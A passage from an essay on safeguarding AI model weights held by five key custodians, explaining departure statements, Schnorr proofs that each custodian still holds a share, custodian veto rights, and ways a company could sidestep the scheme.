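A departing custodian should send a statement about the departure directly to whoever publishes the record, without passing it through the company. The custodian's contract must allow this, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise keep every departing custodian silent. If no statement arrives, the record should show that, because someone who left under pressure may be afraid to say so but may still decline to write that all is well.

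**Regular proof that each custodian still holds a share.** A custodian can prove this without revealing the share, using a method that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989. It relies on a fixed public number *g*. Raising *g* to a power and keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back to the power. When the custodians receive their shares, the record publishes *P* = *g*ˢ for each share *s*. Then, every few months:

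1. The custodian picks a random number *r* and sends the auditor *R* = *g*ʳ.
2. The auditor replies with a random number *c*.
3. The custodian answers with *z* = *r* + *cs*.
4. The auditor checks that *g*ᶻ = *R* × *P*ᶜ.

With the share of 30 from the first example, *r* = 11 and *c* = 7, the custodian answers 11 + 7 × 30 = 221. The check works because *g*²²¹ = *g*¹¹ × (*g*³⁰)⁷. Someone without the share would have to guess *c* in advance to pass the check. The answer hides the share because *r* is secret, but the custodian must pick a new *r* every time, because two answers with the same *r* would let the auditor calculate the share.

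A copied share would also pass this test, and so would one person answering for three custodians. Multichain's 21 servers would have passed it every day. The auditor should therefore also see all five custodians at the same time, each using their own equipment. Refreshing the shares just before the test would make older copies useless, but a thief who also got the new share could still pass.

Special hardware could help with Multichain's problem. NEAR, a blockchain with a similar divided key, publishes its operators and shows live figures for how many must cooperate and how many run on processors that seal off their memory. In principle, the owner of a cloud account can shut such a machine down but can't read the key share inside it. These are the project's own claims, and the figures don't show whether one person controls several operators.

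Somebody also needs the power to block a new custodian, just as Peru's defendants needed the right to challenge a judge as well as the judge's name. The simplest version lets any two of the current five custodians veto a new one. Leaders who wanted to add a stand-in over the others' objections would then already need four friendly custodians, which is more than the three they need to unlock the weights. Two corrupt custodians could veto honest candidates, but that would leave seats empty without unlocking the weights.

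The custodians can enforce this themselves. Once the original key and its curve have been destroyed, a new custodian can get a working share only with the help of at least three existing ones, who can refuse until the notice period ends. The company could still lock a decrypted copy under a key of its own, and the record would then be accurate but describe a key that no longer protects anything. To catch this, an auditor would have to check regularly which copies of the weights exist and which key locks each one.
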